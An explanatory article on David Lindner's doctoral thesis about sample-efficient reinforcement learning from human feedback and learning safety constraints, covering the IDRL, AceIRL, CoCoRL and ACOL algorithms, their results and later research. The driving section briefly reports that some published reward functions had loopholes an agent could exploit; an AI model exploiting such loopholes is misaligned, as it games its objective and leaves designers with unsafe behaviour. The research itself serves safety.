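# David Lindner's doctoral thesis on safe and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback

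## The thesis and its two research questions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes the reward function, the rule that scores the agent's actions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces this hand-written rule with data from people, such as ratings of the agent's behaviour or demonstrations of the task. David Lindner develops four algorithms for RLHF in his doctoral dissertation, *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (ETH Zurich, 2023, no. 29577). He poses two questions in the introduction: "How can we make RLHF more sample efficient?" and "How can we learn constraints from human feedback?"

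A method is sample-efficient if it needs little data to reach a given result. The scarce data here are mostly human answers, since good feedback takes time, effort and often expertise. A constraint is a limit that behaviour must respect regardless of reward. Most RLHF methods fit everything people care about into a single reward function, but Lindner argues that some preferences work more like rules.

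Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich and Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research supervised the thesis. Dorsa Sadigh, lead author on the work behind a driving simulator that Lindner uses in two chapters, was a co-examiner. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *David Lindner*, from his time at ETH, Lindner gave a longer-range motive than the thesis does. He called the chance that very capable AI systems will pose an existential risk in the coming decades "non-negligible", and attributed much of that risk to the difficulty of specifying objectives. He thought systems could learn their objectives from people instead, but only if such learning scales and stays competitive, which is why he was interested in sample efficiency. Lindner now works on AI alignment at Google DeepMind.

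### Why driving resists a hand-written reward

Reinforcement learning has done best on tasks where success is easy to measure, such as winning at Go or making a sorting algorithm run faster. Driving has no single measure of success, because drivers weigh safety, comfort and efficiency together. A reward function for driving has to cover all of these and give a signal often enough for the agent to learn from it. Lindner cites a review by Knox and colleagues of reward functions from research on autonomous driving. Many of the functions failed basic consistency checks. Some left out important attributes, some had loopholes that an agent could exploit, and some included extra terms, meant to speed up learning, that could lead to unsafe driving.

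Even with a complete list of objectives, a designer still has to decide how to combine them. If the designer adds speed and safety into one total, enough speed can make up for some danger. Most people would rather treat safety as a limit and arrive as quickly as possible within it.

*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how penalties and constraints differ when circumstances change. It describes a simulated car that earns reward for holding a target velocity and should also stay in its lane and keep its distance from other cars. If the designer encodes those driving rules as a penalty subtracted from the reward, the penalty would need new tuning for each change. When the task changes to pulling over to the right, the old penalty is too strong and the car fails to pull over. When the task stays the same but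 three vehicles block the road, the penalty is too weak, and the car tries to get through them to keep up its speed. With the same rules encoded as constraints, the car pulls over safely in the first case and stops before the blockage in the second.

### Policies, returns and constraints

The usual mathematical model of such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, a reward function r, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. In Sadigh's simulator, for example, the agent's state holds the car's position, heading and velocity, and an action combines steering with acceleration. A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, possibly at random. The return of a policy is the total reward it is expected to collect:

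G(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E averages over chance in the environment and in the policy. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The discount can be dropped in problems with a fixed number of steps. Regret is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy found.

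Much of the thesis relies on a second form of the return. Let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times, discounted in the same way, that a policy takes action a in state s. The return is then the sum of μ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions. Often the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance to the lane centre. The policy then affects the return only through its feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of those features. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same return, whatever the weights.

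A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds cost functions c₁, …, cₙ and a threshold ξᵢ for each. The expected total cost Jᵢ(π) has the same form as the return, with cᵢ in place of r. The problem becomes:

maximise G(π) over all policies π, subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ ξᵢ for every i from 1 to n

Suppose a car chooses once between a fast route with cost 1 and a slow route with cost 0, the fast route earns more reward, and the threshold is 0.5. The best permitted policy takes the fast route at random half the time. A CMDP may therefore need a randomized policy, although an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is optimal. This notion of safety has a weakness, because the threshold limits only the average cost and every trip on the fast route has a cost of twice the threshold. A threshold of zero would rule out any cost, since costs cannot be negative, but it might leave the car with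 little it can do.

### What people can tell an agent

The most common form of RLHF trains a reward model to predict how much reward a state or a piece of behaviour deserves. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to score well on those predictions. Lindner uses the term RLHF broadly, for any reinforcement learning that uses human feedback instead of an explicit reward function, including learning from demonstrations. The language-model work that made the term familiar mostly relies on comparisons.

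Demonstrations show the agent what to do. They carry a lot of information, but some tasks are too hard or too specialised for people to demonstrate, and an agent that learns from demonstrations has trouble outperforming its teacher. Ratings are easier to give, because a person only has to score behaviour or mark it as good or bad, but the scale is often arbitrary and can drift as the rater goes on. Comparisons need no scale, because the person only says which of two pieces of behaviour is better. A statistical formula called the Bradley-Terry model links these choices to rewards. Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, so a learner may need many. A request for a rating or a comparison is called a query.

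Learning a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The task is to find a reward function under which the expert's observed behaviour is optimal. Such a function always exists, because a reward that gives every action in every state the same score makes all policies equally good. But that reward is useless for training an agent, and less trivial rewards can also fit the same behaviour equally well.

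IRL methods therefore need a principle for choosing among the candidates. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, which means matching how often the expert visits each state and takes each action while otherwise assuming as little as possible about the expert's choices. Both principles lead to a single answer without adding evidence about what the expert wanted.

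Constraints make the ambiguity worse, since a driver who slows down for a speed limit can look like a driver who enjoys going slowly. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider drivers who turn left or right at a junction for reasons the learner does not know. The drivers have different goals, but they all keep a proper distance and avoid crashes. A learner that recovers these shared limits could then plan a safe route straight ahead, even though nobody has demonstrated one.

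### How RLHF differs from ordinary active learning

Active learning can save human effort by letting the learner choose which data to collect next. In image classification, for example, a typical method has people label the images the classifier is least certain about. Earlier work on RLHF often borrowed such methods directly. Lindner objects that the goal in RLHF is a good policy rather than an accurate reward model, and that the agent must explore before it has anything to ask about.

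*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of why the goal matters. A robot has four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it does not know, and it can ask for ratings of a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Because of the walls, only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so no rating of either could change the robot's choice. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, whereas a method that aims for an equally accurate reward everywhere would query all four. This makes the problem more like Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a function's maximum using few evaluations, than like learning the whole function.

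The robot can skip asking about the pear only while the walls stay where they are. If a new route led to the pear, the robot would have to go back and ask. Lindner acknowledges that the method looks for a good policy in only one environment.

Exploration matters because an agent has to act before there is any behaviour for a person to judge, whereas an image classifier can start from millions of unlabelled pictures. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of an agent at a crossroads with four paths to different objects, one of them a treasure, and an expert who recommends a path. The expert may prefer the treasure but recommend another path because the treasure is very hard to reach. Until the agent has tried the paths, it cannot tell whether the advice reflects what the expert values or how difficult the terrain is.

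This gives "sample efficiency" two meanings in the thesis. In the food example, answers to queries are harder to obtain than moves, so efficiency is measured by the number of human answers. In the crossroads example, the samples are steps in the environment, each of which also reveals what the expert would do. A method can need few human answers but many environment steps, or the reverse.

### The four main chapters

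Chapters 3 to 6 each present one algorithm and draw on a separate paper. Chapters 3 and 4 deal with rewards, and chapters 5 and 6 with constraints.

| Chapter | Algorithm | Human feedback | What it learns | Source paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) | Ratings or comparisons of states and behaviour | A reward model | Lindner and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021 |
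| 4 | Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AceIRL) | An expert's actions in the states the agent visits | A reward function | Lindner and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022 |
| 5 | Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) | Safe demonstrations with unknown rewards | Constraints shared by the demonstrations | Lindner and colleagues, preprint 2023, AISTATS 2024 |
| 6 | Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL) | Noisy feedback on whether an option is safe | One constraint, for a known reward | Lindner and colleagues, ICML 2022 |

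The chapters do not divide neatly between the two research questions. ACOL addresses efficiency as well as constraints because it chooses its own queries, whereas CoCoRL uses a fixed set of demonstrations. ACOL also simplifies the setting by picking the best option from a finite list, such as a set of ready-made controllers for a car, and does not address the problem of exploring an environment step by step.

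The thesis has no chapter on two subjects that a reader might expect: how people actually give feedback, and large language models. Lindner cites work on human feedback in the introduction, and in the conclusion he says that extended studies with human participants are the main thing missing between his algorithms and real applications. He and El-Assady argue for more realistic models of people in a separate paper, *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022). The introduction mentions the success of large language models with RLHF, but the experiments use small artificial problems, simulated robots and simulated cars, and Lindner leaves language models to future work.

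## Learning rewards with fewer questions and better exploration

Chapter 3 presents Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), an algorithm that reduces the number of questions a person has to answer. Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AceIRL), from chapter 4, reduces the number of steps taken in the environment.

### How IDRL chooses a question

Lindner and colleagues designed IDRL to keep a probability distribution over reward functions and update it after every answer. The obvious way to choose a query would be to ask whatever reveals most about which policy is optimal. Lindner gives two reasons against this. There are too many possible policies to keep a probability for each, and it hardly matters which policy is best if the leading candidates would earn almost the same return. IDRL therefore keeps a small set of candidates and asks about the differences between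 their returns:

1. Sample several reward functions from the current distribution and find a good policy for each. These policies are the candidates.
2. Pick the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query that should reduce this uncertainty the most.
4. Update the distribution with the answer and repeat. At the end, train a policy on the average reward function.

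Steps 2 and 3 correspond to two formulas. Ĝ(π) is the current belief about the return of policy π, D is the set of past queries and answers, and ŷ is the predicted answer to query q:

(π₁, π₂) maximise Entropy[ Ĝ(π) − Ĝ(π′) | D ] over all pairs of candidates

q* maximises InformationGain[ Ĝ(π₁) − Ĝ(π₂) ; (q, ŷ) | D ] over all available queries

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is, and information gain is the expected drop in entropy once the answer arrives. Both are easy to compute if the reward model is a Gaussian process, which gives the rewards of all states a joint normal distribution and assumes that similar states have similar rewards. A return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the difference between two returns is also normally distributed, and its entropy depends only on its variance. The formulas then become:

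(π₁, π₂) maximise Var[ Ĝ(π) − Ĝ(π′) | D ]

q* minimises Var[ Ĝ(π₁) − Ĝ(π₂) | D and the answer to q ]

In this model, the remaining variance depends on the question but not on the answer, so the agent can calculate it before asking. The calculation is exact for any query whose answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus Gaussian noise, such as a rating of one state or a whole clip. Comparisons give yes-or-no answers, which Lindner approximates as weighted sums of the same kind.

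In the food example from the introduction, the cherry lies on both plausible routes and cancels out, so the difference in return is the reward of the apple minus the reward of the corn. Suppose the four rewards are independent, each has a variance of 1, and ratings are exact. The difference then has a variance of 2. Asking about the cherry or the pear leaves this variance unchanged, while asking about the apple lowers it to 1, and then asking about the corn lowers it to 0.

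Lindner also connects IDRL to research on multi-armed bandits, problems that involve choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. ACOL, the thesis's active method for learning constraints, builds on the same field. Fiez and colleagues designed RAGE, an algorithm that finds the best option when the learner can measure only related quantities, much as a person can rate states but not whole policies. Lindner shows that in small environments with linear rewards, IDRL's two steps closely resemble RAGE's selection rule. However, RAGE fixes how to spread its queries over a whole round, while IDRL updates its choice of query after each answer. The resemblance is not enough to extend RAGE's theoretical guarantees to IDRL.

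### Results for IDRL

In all the experiments, a program answers the agent's queries using a true reward function that the agent cannot see. In three sets of small environments, IDRL found better policies than the other methods with the same number of queries, although its reward model was usually less accurate over the environment as a whole. This is the most direct evidence for Lindner's claim that an accurate reward model is the wrong goal.

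IDRL's advantage was clearest in two corridor tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A simulated robot, either a swimmer or a four-legged "ant", has to move forward and stop at a goal, and the program rates short clips of its movement. After 20 queries, the average regret for the swimmer was 2.4 with IDRL, 11.8 with random queries, and 12.0 and 13.3 with two methods that consider only the reward. For the ant, it was 2.2 with IDRL and 15 to 17.5 with the other methods. IDRL's queries were close to the robot's starting point at first and moved further along the corridor as the policy improved. The other methods spread their queries over the whole reachable area.

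These gains required much more computing. IDRL took about 40 hours per run, compared with 2 to 3 for the baselines, mainly because it retrained its candidate policies after every query. Training the candidates only once, at the start, cut the time to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant. This raised regret to 7.6 and 12, respectively, still below the baselines. The experiment also left out the two rival methods that take the environment into account. One needed too much computing to run on this task, and the other works only with comparison queries.

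IDRL's lead was smaller in Sadigh's driving simulator, where the agent asked for comparisons of whole trajectories and chose its questions from all pairs of 200 precomputed policies. IDRL did only slightly better than a method that maximises information about the reward.

For harder tasks, Lindner replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network and estimates uncertainty only in its last layer. This version of IDRL learned eight standard MuJoCo tasks from 1,400 synthetic comparisons each. On average it learned good policies faster than random querying, but it did about as well on some tasks and worse on a few, including HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot has to run. It also took about 80 hours on a graphics processor instead of 20, because it trains three extra candidate policies. The results may differ between tasks partly because of which clips are available, not just how IDRL chooses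 among them. IDRL can use clips from its candidate policies, and on one task it did better without them.

### Choosing preference data for language models

Training several candidate policies takes far more compute when each policy is a large language model. Later work on language models mostly still chooses queries by their uncertainty but drops the set of candidate policies. A query is usually a prompt with two responses, and a person or another model picks the better one. Researchers disagree on whether actively choosing queries works better than choosing them at random.

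Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from actively choosing comparisons. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. Their active method first kept the prompts on which the model's responses were most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. These models did not win significantly more often than models trained on random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Active choice helped mainly where training was unstable. When the small model Gemma-2B learned to avoid harmful answers, some runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points, whereas it barely changed with active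 choice.

The rule for selecting which responses to compare makes a large difference in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a study from Krause's group at ETH. For each prompt, 30 language models of very different strength write responses, the rule picks two of the responses, and a large language model judges which is better. The researchers then used the pairs to fine-tune a language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. Before training, the language model's average score was 0.506 on four benchmarks, and the reward model's was 0.290 on a benchmark for reward models.

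| Rule for choosing two responses | Gain of the language model | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that are each plausibly the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One plausibly best and one plausibly worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
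| Always the same small and large model (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For fine-tuning, the older active methods did worse than random choice. The two new rules, designed to find pairs with a large gap in quality, beat random choice by 0.074 and 0.081, and 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues explain that methods searching for the best response often compare two strong answers, from which the language model learns little. They did not test IDRL, but its neural-network version could have the same weakness because it also draws its comparisons from policies that are likely to be good.

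DeltaQwen complicates the case for active learning. It needs no judgements, because it assumes the large model's answer is better, yet it gave the highest gain in fine-tuning. However, its pairs were poor for training reward models, and it did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

Oh and colleagues also favoured large predicted gaps, but without success, probably because their responses all came from the one model in training. Responses from a pool of 30 models differ much more. The new rules require fewer judgements, but using the pool means generating responses from many models for every prompt.

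In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) address the computation needed to estimate uncertainty. They added 100 small networks to a reward model and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. This increased the number of parameters by less than 5%. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, and the algorithm selects the pair on which the networks disagree most for comparison. With a 9-billion-parameter model and simulated human choices, the method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match standard RLHF with 200,000.

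Some of this tenfold saving comes from changes other than asking better questions. The standard method collects all its comparisons from the original model. The new method keeps updating the model as answers arrive and uses a modified training rule that prevents a late collapse in performance. The fairest test of active choice is therefore against a version with the same updates but random pairs. Asghari and colleagues plot a higher win rate for active choice in that test, but do not state how many labels it saves. The thousandfold saving they give for a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

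Theoretical guarantees for choosing comparisons are also recent. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still listed practical algorithms for active query selection as an open problem. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) question the classical experimental design rules that many active methods borrow, because those rules ignore the structure of preference data. They give the first bound on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is, and report that their algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference data.

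### How AceIRL explores

IDRL chooses queries from a given list but does not address how the agent finds states worth asking about. AceIRL addresses this exploration problem when the feedback is an expert's actions. At each step, the agent observes the next state and the action the expert would have taken.

Many rewards can explain the same expert, so AceIRL aims to recover the feasible set, which contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. Extending work by Metelli and colleagues to tasks with a fixed number of steps H, Lindner characterises this set exactly. Every feasible reward at step h has the form:

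r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[ V_{h+1}(s′) ] − A_h(s, a) · 1[the expert never takes a in s]

Here s′ is the next state and V can be any assignment of values to states. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and A is any penalty of zero or more for actions the expert avoids. The agent has to learn how the environment behaves, which affects the expectation, and which actions the expert takes, which affects the last term.

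Mistakes about the two add up. For every true feasible reward, the estimated set contains one whose error at (s, a) is at most:

A_h(s, a) · |error in the expert's probability of taking a| + Σ V_{h+1}(s′) · |error in the probability of reaching s′|

The agent cannot observe these errors, but it can bound them from its visit counts. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits. A simple version of the algorithm, AceIRL Greedy, treats the bound as a reward and plans a route to maximize its total.

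The full version predicts how much uncertainty will remain after the next batch of exploration, so it avoids returning to a state more often than necessary. It also focuses on policies that could plausibly be optimal, as IDRL does, because an error in a state that no good policy visits does little harm. Finding the exploration policy then becomes a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

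With high probability, AceIRL reaches accuracy ε, measured by the return of the resulting policies, after a number of samples of order:

H⁵ · r_max² · |S| · |A| / ε²

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, r_max is the largest possible reward, and the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as many samples. Lindner obtains the same bound for uniform sampling with a generative model, a simulator that can start from any state on request. A robot in the real world has no such simulator and must travel to a state before it can learn anything there. The result means that, in the worst case, having to travel does not raise the order of the bound. Lindner also proves a second bound for the full algorithm, which is tighter when the expert's actions are clearly better than the alternatives.

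### Results for AceIRL

Lindner tested AceIRL with an artificial expert in small simulated environments, with 50 random seeds per environment. The table gives the average number of samples needed to bring normalised regret below 0.4, where 0 is the best policy and 1 the worst. Four Paths is a version of the crossroads example from the introduction.

| Environment | Episodes between updates | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | Full AceIRL |
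|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 50 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Four Paths | 100 | 17,840 | 32,760 | 14,080 |
| Four Paths | 200 | 17,840 | 52,000 | 16,160 |
| Double Chain | 50 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Double Chain | 200 | 23,640 | 37,200 | 20,400 |
| Chain | 1 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 1 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

Full AceIRL needed about 40% fewer samples than random exploration in Four Paths and about half as many in Double Chain when it updated its exploration policy often. With 200 episodes between updates, most of the advantage disappeared. The greedy version was affected more because it kept returning to places that had been uncertain at the last update. There was no gain in Gridworld.

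A simulator still helps in practice, even though the worst-case bounds match. Uniform sampling with a generative model needed only 1,900 samples in Four Paths. Supplying the samples would also be demanding for a human expert. Each sample includes an expert action, so 10,780 samples would require the expert to give advice 10,780 times, unless the agent can read the actions from existing data.

### Later theory of inverse reinforcement learning

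Lindner and colleagues' 2022 AceIRL paper left open whether IRL is inherently harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Answering this requires a lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm needs in the worst case. Komanduru and Honorio had already proved one in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), but it covered only identifying one reward function from a finite set.

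Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first lower bound for recovering the whole feasible set. Even with a generative model, the number of samples must be of order:

H³ · |S| · |A| · (|S| + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure. They also showed that uniform sampling matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound grows with the square of the number of states, whereas Lindner's upper bound for AceIRL grows only linearly. Both can hold because AceIRL solves an easier problem. Metelli and colleagues point out that its guarantee compares the estimated set with reference rewards chosen in advance, while theirs covers the worst reward in the set. AceIRL may also return rewards outside the range allowed for the true rewards.

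Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, found a more serious weakness in AceIRL's error measure, which does not properly account for mistakes about the environment. They constructed pairs of problems where the error on that measure is zero although the corresponding rewards are far apart. By their calculation, AceIRL's rate also grows with |S|² when it must hold for all feasible rewards at once. Their own algorithm achieves a similar rate under a stricter measure. They also proved a lower bound for agents that, like AceIRL, have to explore step by step. This bound nearly matches their algorithm's rate when there are at least as many actions as states.

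The feasible set is a poor target for large problems. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved that the number of expert samples needed to learn it grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even if rewards and transitions are linear in a few known features. They proposed scoring each candidate reward by the expert's regret under it, with a low score indicating a good fit. The learner then only has to judge whether a given reward is compatible enough. For linear problems, the amount of exploration their algorithm needs depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. This partly achieves the extension to large and continuous environments that Lindner had called for.

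The same work partly answers the question about difficulty. In small environments, judging rewards in this way has the same worst-case rate as reward-free exploration, in which an agent explores before learning which reward to maximise. Lindner had noticed the similarity between the two problems and adapted AceIRL to reward-free exploration, where it outperformed an existing method when updates were rare.

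All of these guarantees assume that the expert acts optimally, but people often do not. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, extended their method to suboptimal experts without changing the rates for exploring the environment, but the learner must know in advance a range for how far the expert falls short of the optimum.

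## Learning constraints from demonstrations and safety labels

Chapters 5 and 6 of the thesis move from learning rewards to learning constraints. Chapter 5 presents Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which learns constraints from safe demonstrations. Chapter 6 presents Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), which learns a constraint by testing options and collecting feedback on whether they are safe.

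### Constraints compared with penalties

In the three driving scenarios from the introduction, a penalty needed retuning while a constraint carried over. Lindner measured this difference by computing, for each scenario, the policy that maximises

reward − λ · cost

for penalty weights λ between 0 and 2. He compared the results with a policy that maximises the reward while keeping the cost below 1. The cost function was the same throughout, but each scenario needed a different λ. Even the smallest λ that kept the cost below 1 gave a lower reward than the constraint did.

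Suppose, for example, that a car can choose a slow manoeuvre with reward 2 and cost 0, a medium one with reward 3 and cost 0.9, or a fast one with reward 8 and cost 2. With a cost limit of 1, the medium manoeuvre is the best permitted choice, but no penalty weight λ on the cost selects it. It beats the fast manoeuvre only if λ is above about 4.5, but it loses to the slow one once λ is above about 1.1. The car switches from the fast manoeuvre to the slow one at λ = 3. If a new task doubles all the rewards, the car switches only at λ = 6, whereas the cost limit of 1 works for both tasks.

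*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly argues that rewards learned through IRL transfer efficiently to new tasks only if the method handles safety explicitly.

### Why inverse reinforcement learning can be unsafe

Ordinary IRL does not model constraints separately, so it has to explain all of the expert's behaviour with a reward. Lindner proves that in some CMDPs, every reward that IRL could infer has an unsafe optimal policy.

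For example, in the introduction's choice between a fast and a slow route, the best permitted policy takes each route half the time. A reward that makes this mixture optimal must score both routes equally, because otherwise always taking the higher-scoring one would be better. But then always taking the fast route is also optimal, even though its cost is twice the limit.

Knowing the drivers' rewards does not solve the problem. Suppose the fast route is worth 1 more than the slow one to a relaxed driver and 3 more to a hurried driver. Because of the limit, both take the fast route half the time. A penalty of 1 on that route explains the relaxed driver's behaviour, but the hurried driver would then always take it. With a penalty of 3, the relaxed driver would never take it. Lindner uses a similar example to prove that a single shared penalty cannot always explain several demonstrations. Both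 proofs establish only that such cases exist, so experiments are needed to measure how often IRL is unsafe in practice.

### How CoCoRL works

CoCoRL uses demonstrations by several people or programs that have different, unknown rewards but satisfy the same unknown constraints. It assumes each cost is a weighted sum of known features, so a policy's expected cost depends only on its feature expectations, f(π).

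This makes mixtures of safe policies safe. If a car has an expected cost of 2 under one policy and 4 under another, tossing a coin before each trip to choose between them gives an expected cost of 3. If both policies are within the limit, their average is too. CoCoRL therefore permits every policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the demonstrations:

f(π) = w₁ f(π₁) + … + w_k f(π_k), where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1

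The set of all these averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations. With two features, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Each side of the hull corresponds to a linear inequality, which is the kind of constraint a CMDP uses. CoCoRL finds the sides with Quickhull, a standard geometric algorithm. It then combines these constraints with the reward for the new task and solves the resulting CMDP with an ordinary solver.

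Suppose three demonstrations have feature expectations (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the true limits are 4 on each feature. The convex hull of these points is the triangle x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + y ≤ 4. For a new reward of 2x + y, CoCoRL returns (4, 0), which has a reward of 8, while the true optimum is (4, 4), with a reward of 12. CoCoRL's solution is safe but too cautious, because no demonstration has high values of both features.

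The rule x + y ≤ 4 is not a true constraint, but every demonstration satisfies it. Lindner proves more generally that, for any policy outside the hull, some possible constraints allow all the demonstrations and forbid that policy. Without further assumptions, therefore, no method can permit more than CoCoRL does and still guarantee safety.

By the safety theorem, every policy in the hull satisfies the true constraints. The demonstrators must be safe, but they need not be good at their tasks. If the environment changes but the true costs and limits stay the same, the agent only has to plan again. The learned constraints remain valid because they apply to the feature totals, however the agent reaches them.

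In practice, the learner has to estimate the feature expectations from recorded trajectories. Lindner calculates how many trajectories m each demonstrator must supply so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no cost exceeds its limit by more than ε:

m > d · log(nk/δ) / (2ε² (1 − γ))

Here d is the number of features, n the number of true constraints and k the number of demonstrators. The proof leaves out a square in a standard inequality, so the formula can underestimate the number of trajectories needed when there are few features and γ is close to 1.

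### When CoCoRL finds the best policy

A safe policy may still perform poorly, such as one that never moves the car, so Lindner also studies when CoCoRL's regret falls to zero. He assumes that rewards are linear in the features and that the demonstrators' rewards and the new reward come from the same distribution.

If the demonstrators are exactly optimal, their feature expectations lie at corners of the true safe set. The best policy for a new reward also lies at a corner, so CoCoRL finds it once somebody has demonstrated that corner. The regret is zero with probability at least 1 − δ after this many demonstrations:

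k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

N is an upper bound on the number of corners. The true safe set in the example above is a square with four corners, so for δ = 0.1 the formula gives 146 demonstrations. The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features. In tests with a single state, CoCoRL needed more demonstrations when there were more features, but the number of constraints made little difference.

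A second theorem covers Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, who choose only among safe policies and pick those with higher returns exponentially more often. It also gives a finite number of demonstrations after which the regret is probably zero, but the proof does not support this. The proof draws policies from the whole safe set, which is normally continuous, and treats the probability density at a corner as the probability of landing exactly on it, which is zero. With more demonstrations, some will still land closer to each corner, so the regret should approach zero in the limit, but the stated rate needs a different proof. Lindner and colleagues repeat the argument in the published version of CoCoRL.

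### Results for CoCoRL

Lindner compared CoCoRL with three ways of using IRL. The first averages the rewards inferred from the individual demonstrations. The second splits each inferred reward into an individual part and a shared penalty. The third receives the demonstrators' true rewards and learns only the shared penalty.

The first tests used 3 × 3 gridworlds, in which an agent earns reward at goal cells and may visit certain other cells only a limited number of times. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL always returned safe policies and approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. It did the same when the goals moved and when the agent's actions started to fail at random. The IRL baselines broke constraints in all three settings. In the unchanged grids, the two baselines without access to the true rewards eventually became safe in about 95% of runs, but they earned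 less than CoCoRL. CoCoRL had the same advantage over IRL in the published paper's tests on 10 × 10 grids.

The second set of tests, run with five random seeds, used a simulated four-way intersection with other traffic. The true constraints limited how often the car could speed, get too close to other cars, collide or leave the road. The definition of "safe" was fairly loose, since the limits allowed speeding in up to 20% of steps and collisions in up to 5%. The learner received only these four features, so it did not have to work out which aspects of driving matter for safety.

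CoCoRL stayed within the limits but needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve a good return. With fewer, the hull was often so small that the solver could not find a policy inside it. The car then switched to a fallback controller that stands still before the intersection and receives no reward. Some of CoCoRL's safety with little data therefore comes from a controller the researchers supplied.

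The IRL baselines usually avoided crashes, which also reduce the reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. They broke the constraints much more often when the demonstrations showed only left and right turns and the car then had to drive straight ahead. CoCoRL remained safe after this change, and also when aggressive drivers replaced the defensive ones in the demonstrations.

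For the published paper, Lindner and colleagues added a stronger baseline, which stores the demonstrated policies and picks whichever earns the most under the new reward. At the intersection, it did better than CoCoRL when the task and the other drivers stayed the same, partly because the researchers gave it perfect copies of the policies. It did much worse on the new task and became unsafe with the aggressive drivers. CoCoRL's advantage is therefore in transfer, and copying the demonstrations may be enough for a task that people have already demonstrated well.

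### How ACOL chooses what to test

Lindner motivates ACOL with the example of a manufacturer choosing from a list of ready-made controllers for a car. The manufacturer can compute each controller's travel time, which serves as the known reward, but needs people to judge whether the controller feels safe and comfortable. It can test unsafe controllers in a simulator, but the one it finally chooses has to be safe.

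Each option has a known feature vector x, and its constraint value is an unknown weighted sum of those features. Testing an option gives a noisy measurement of this value. Because all options share the same weights, one test also provides information about similar options. ACOL computes a confidence interval for every option's value and keeps a set of uncertain options. An option leaves this set when one of the following holds:

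- The whole interval is above the limit, so the option is almost certainly unsafe.
- The whole interval is below the limit, so the option is almost certainly safe.
- Its reward is lower than that of an option already found safe.

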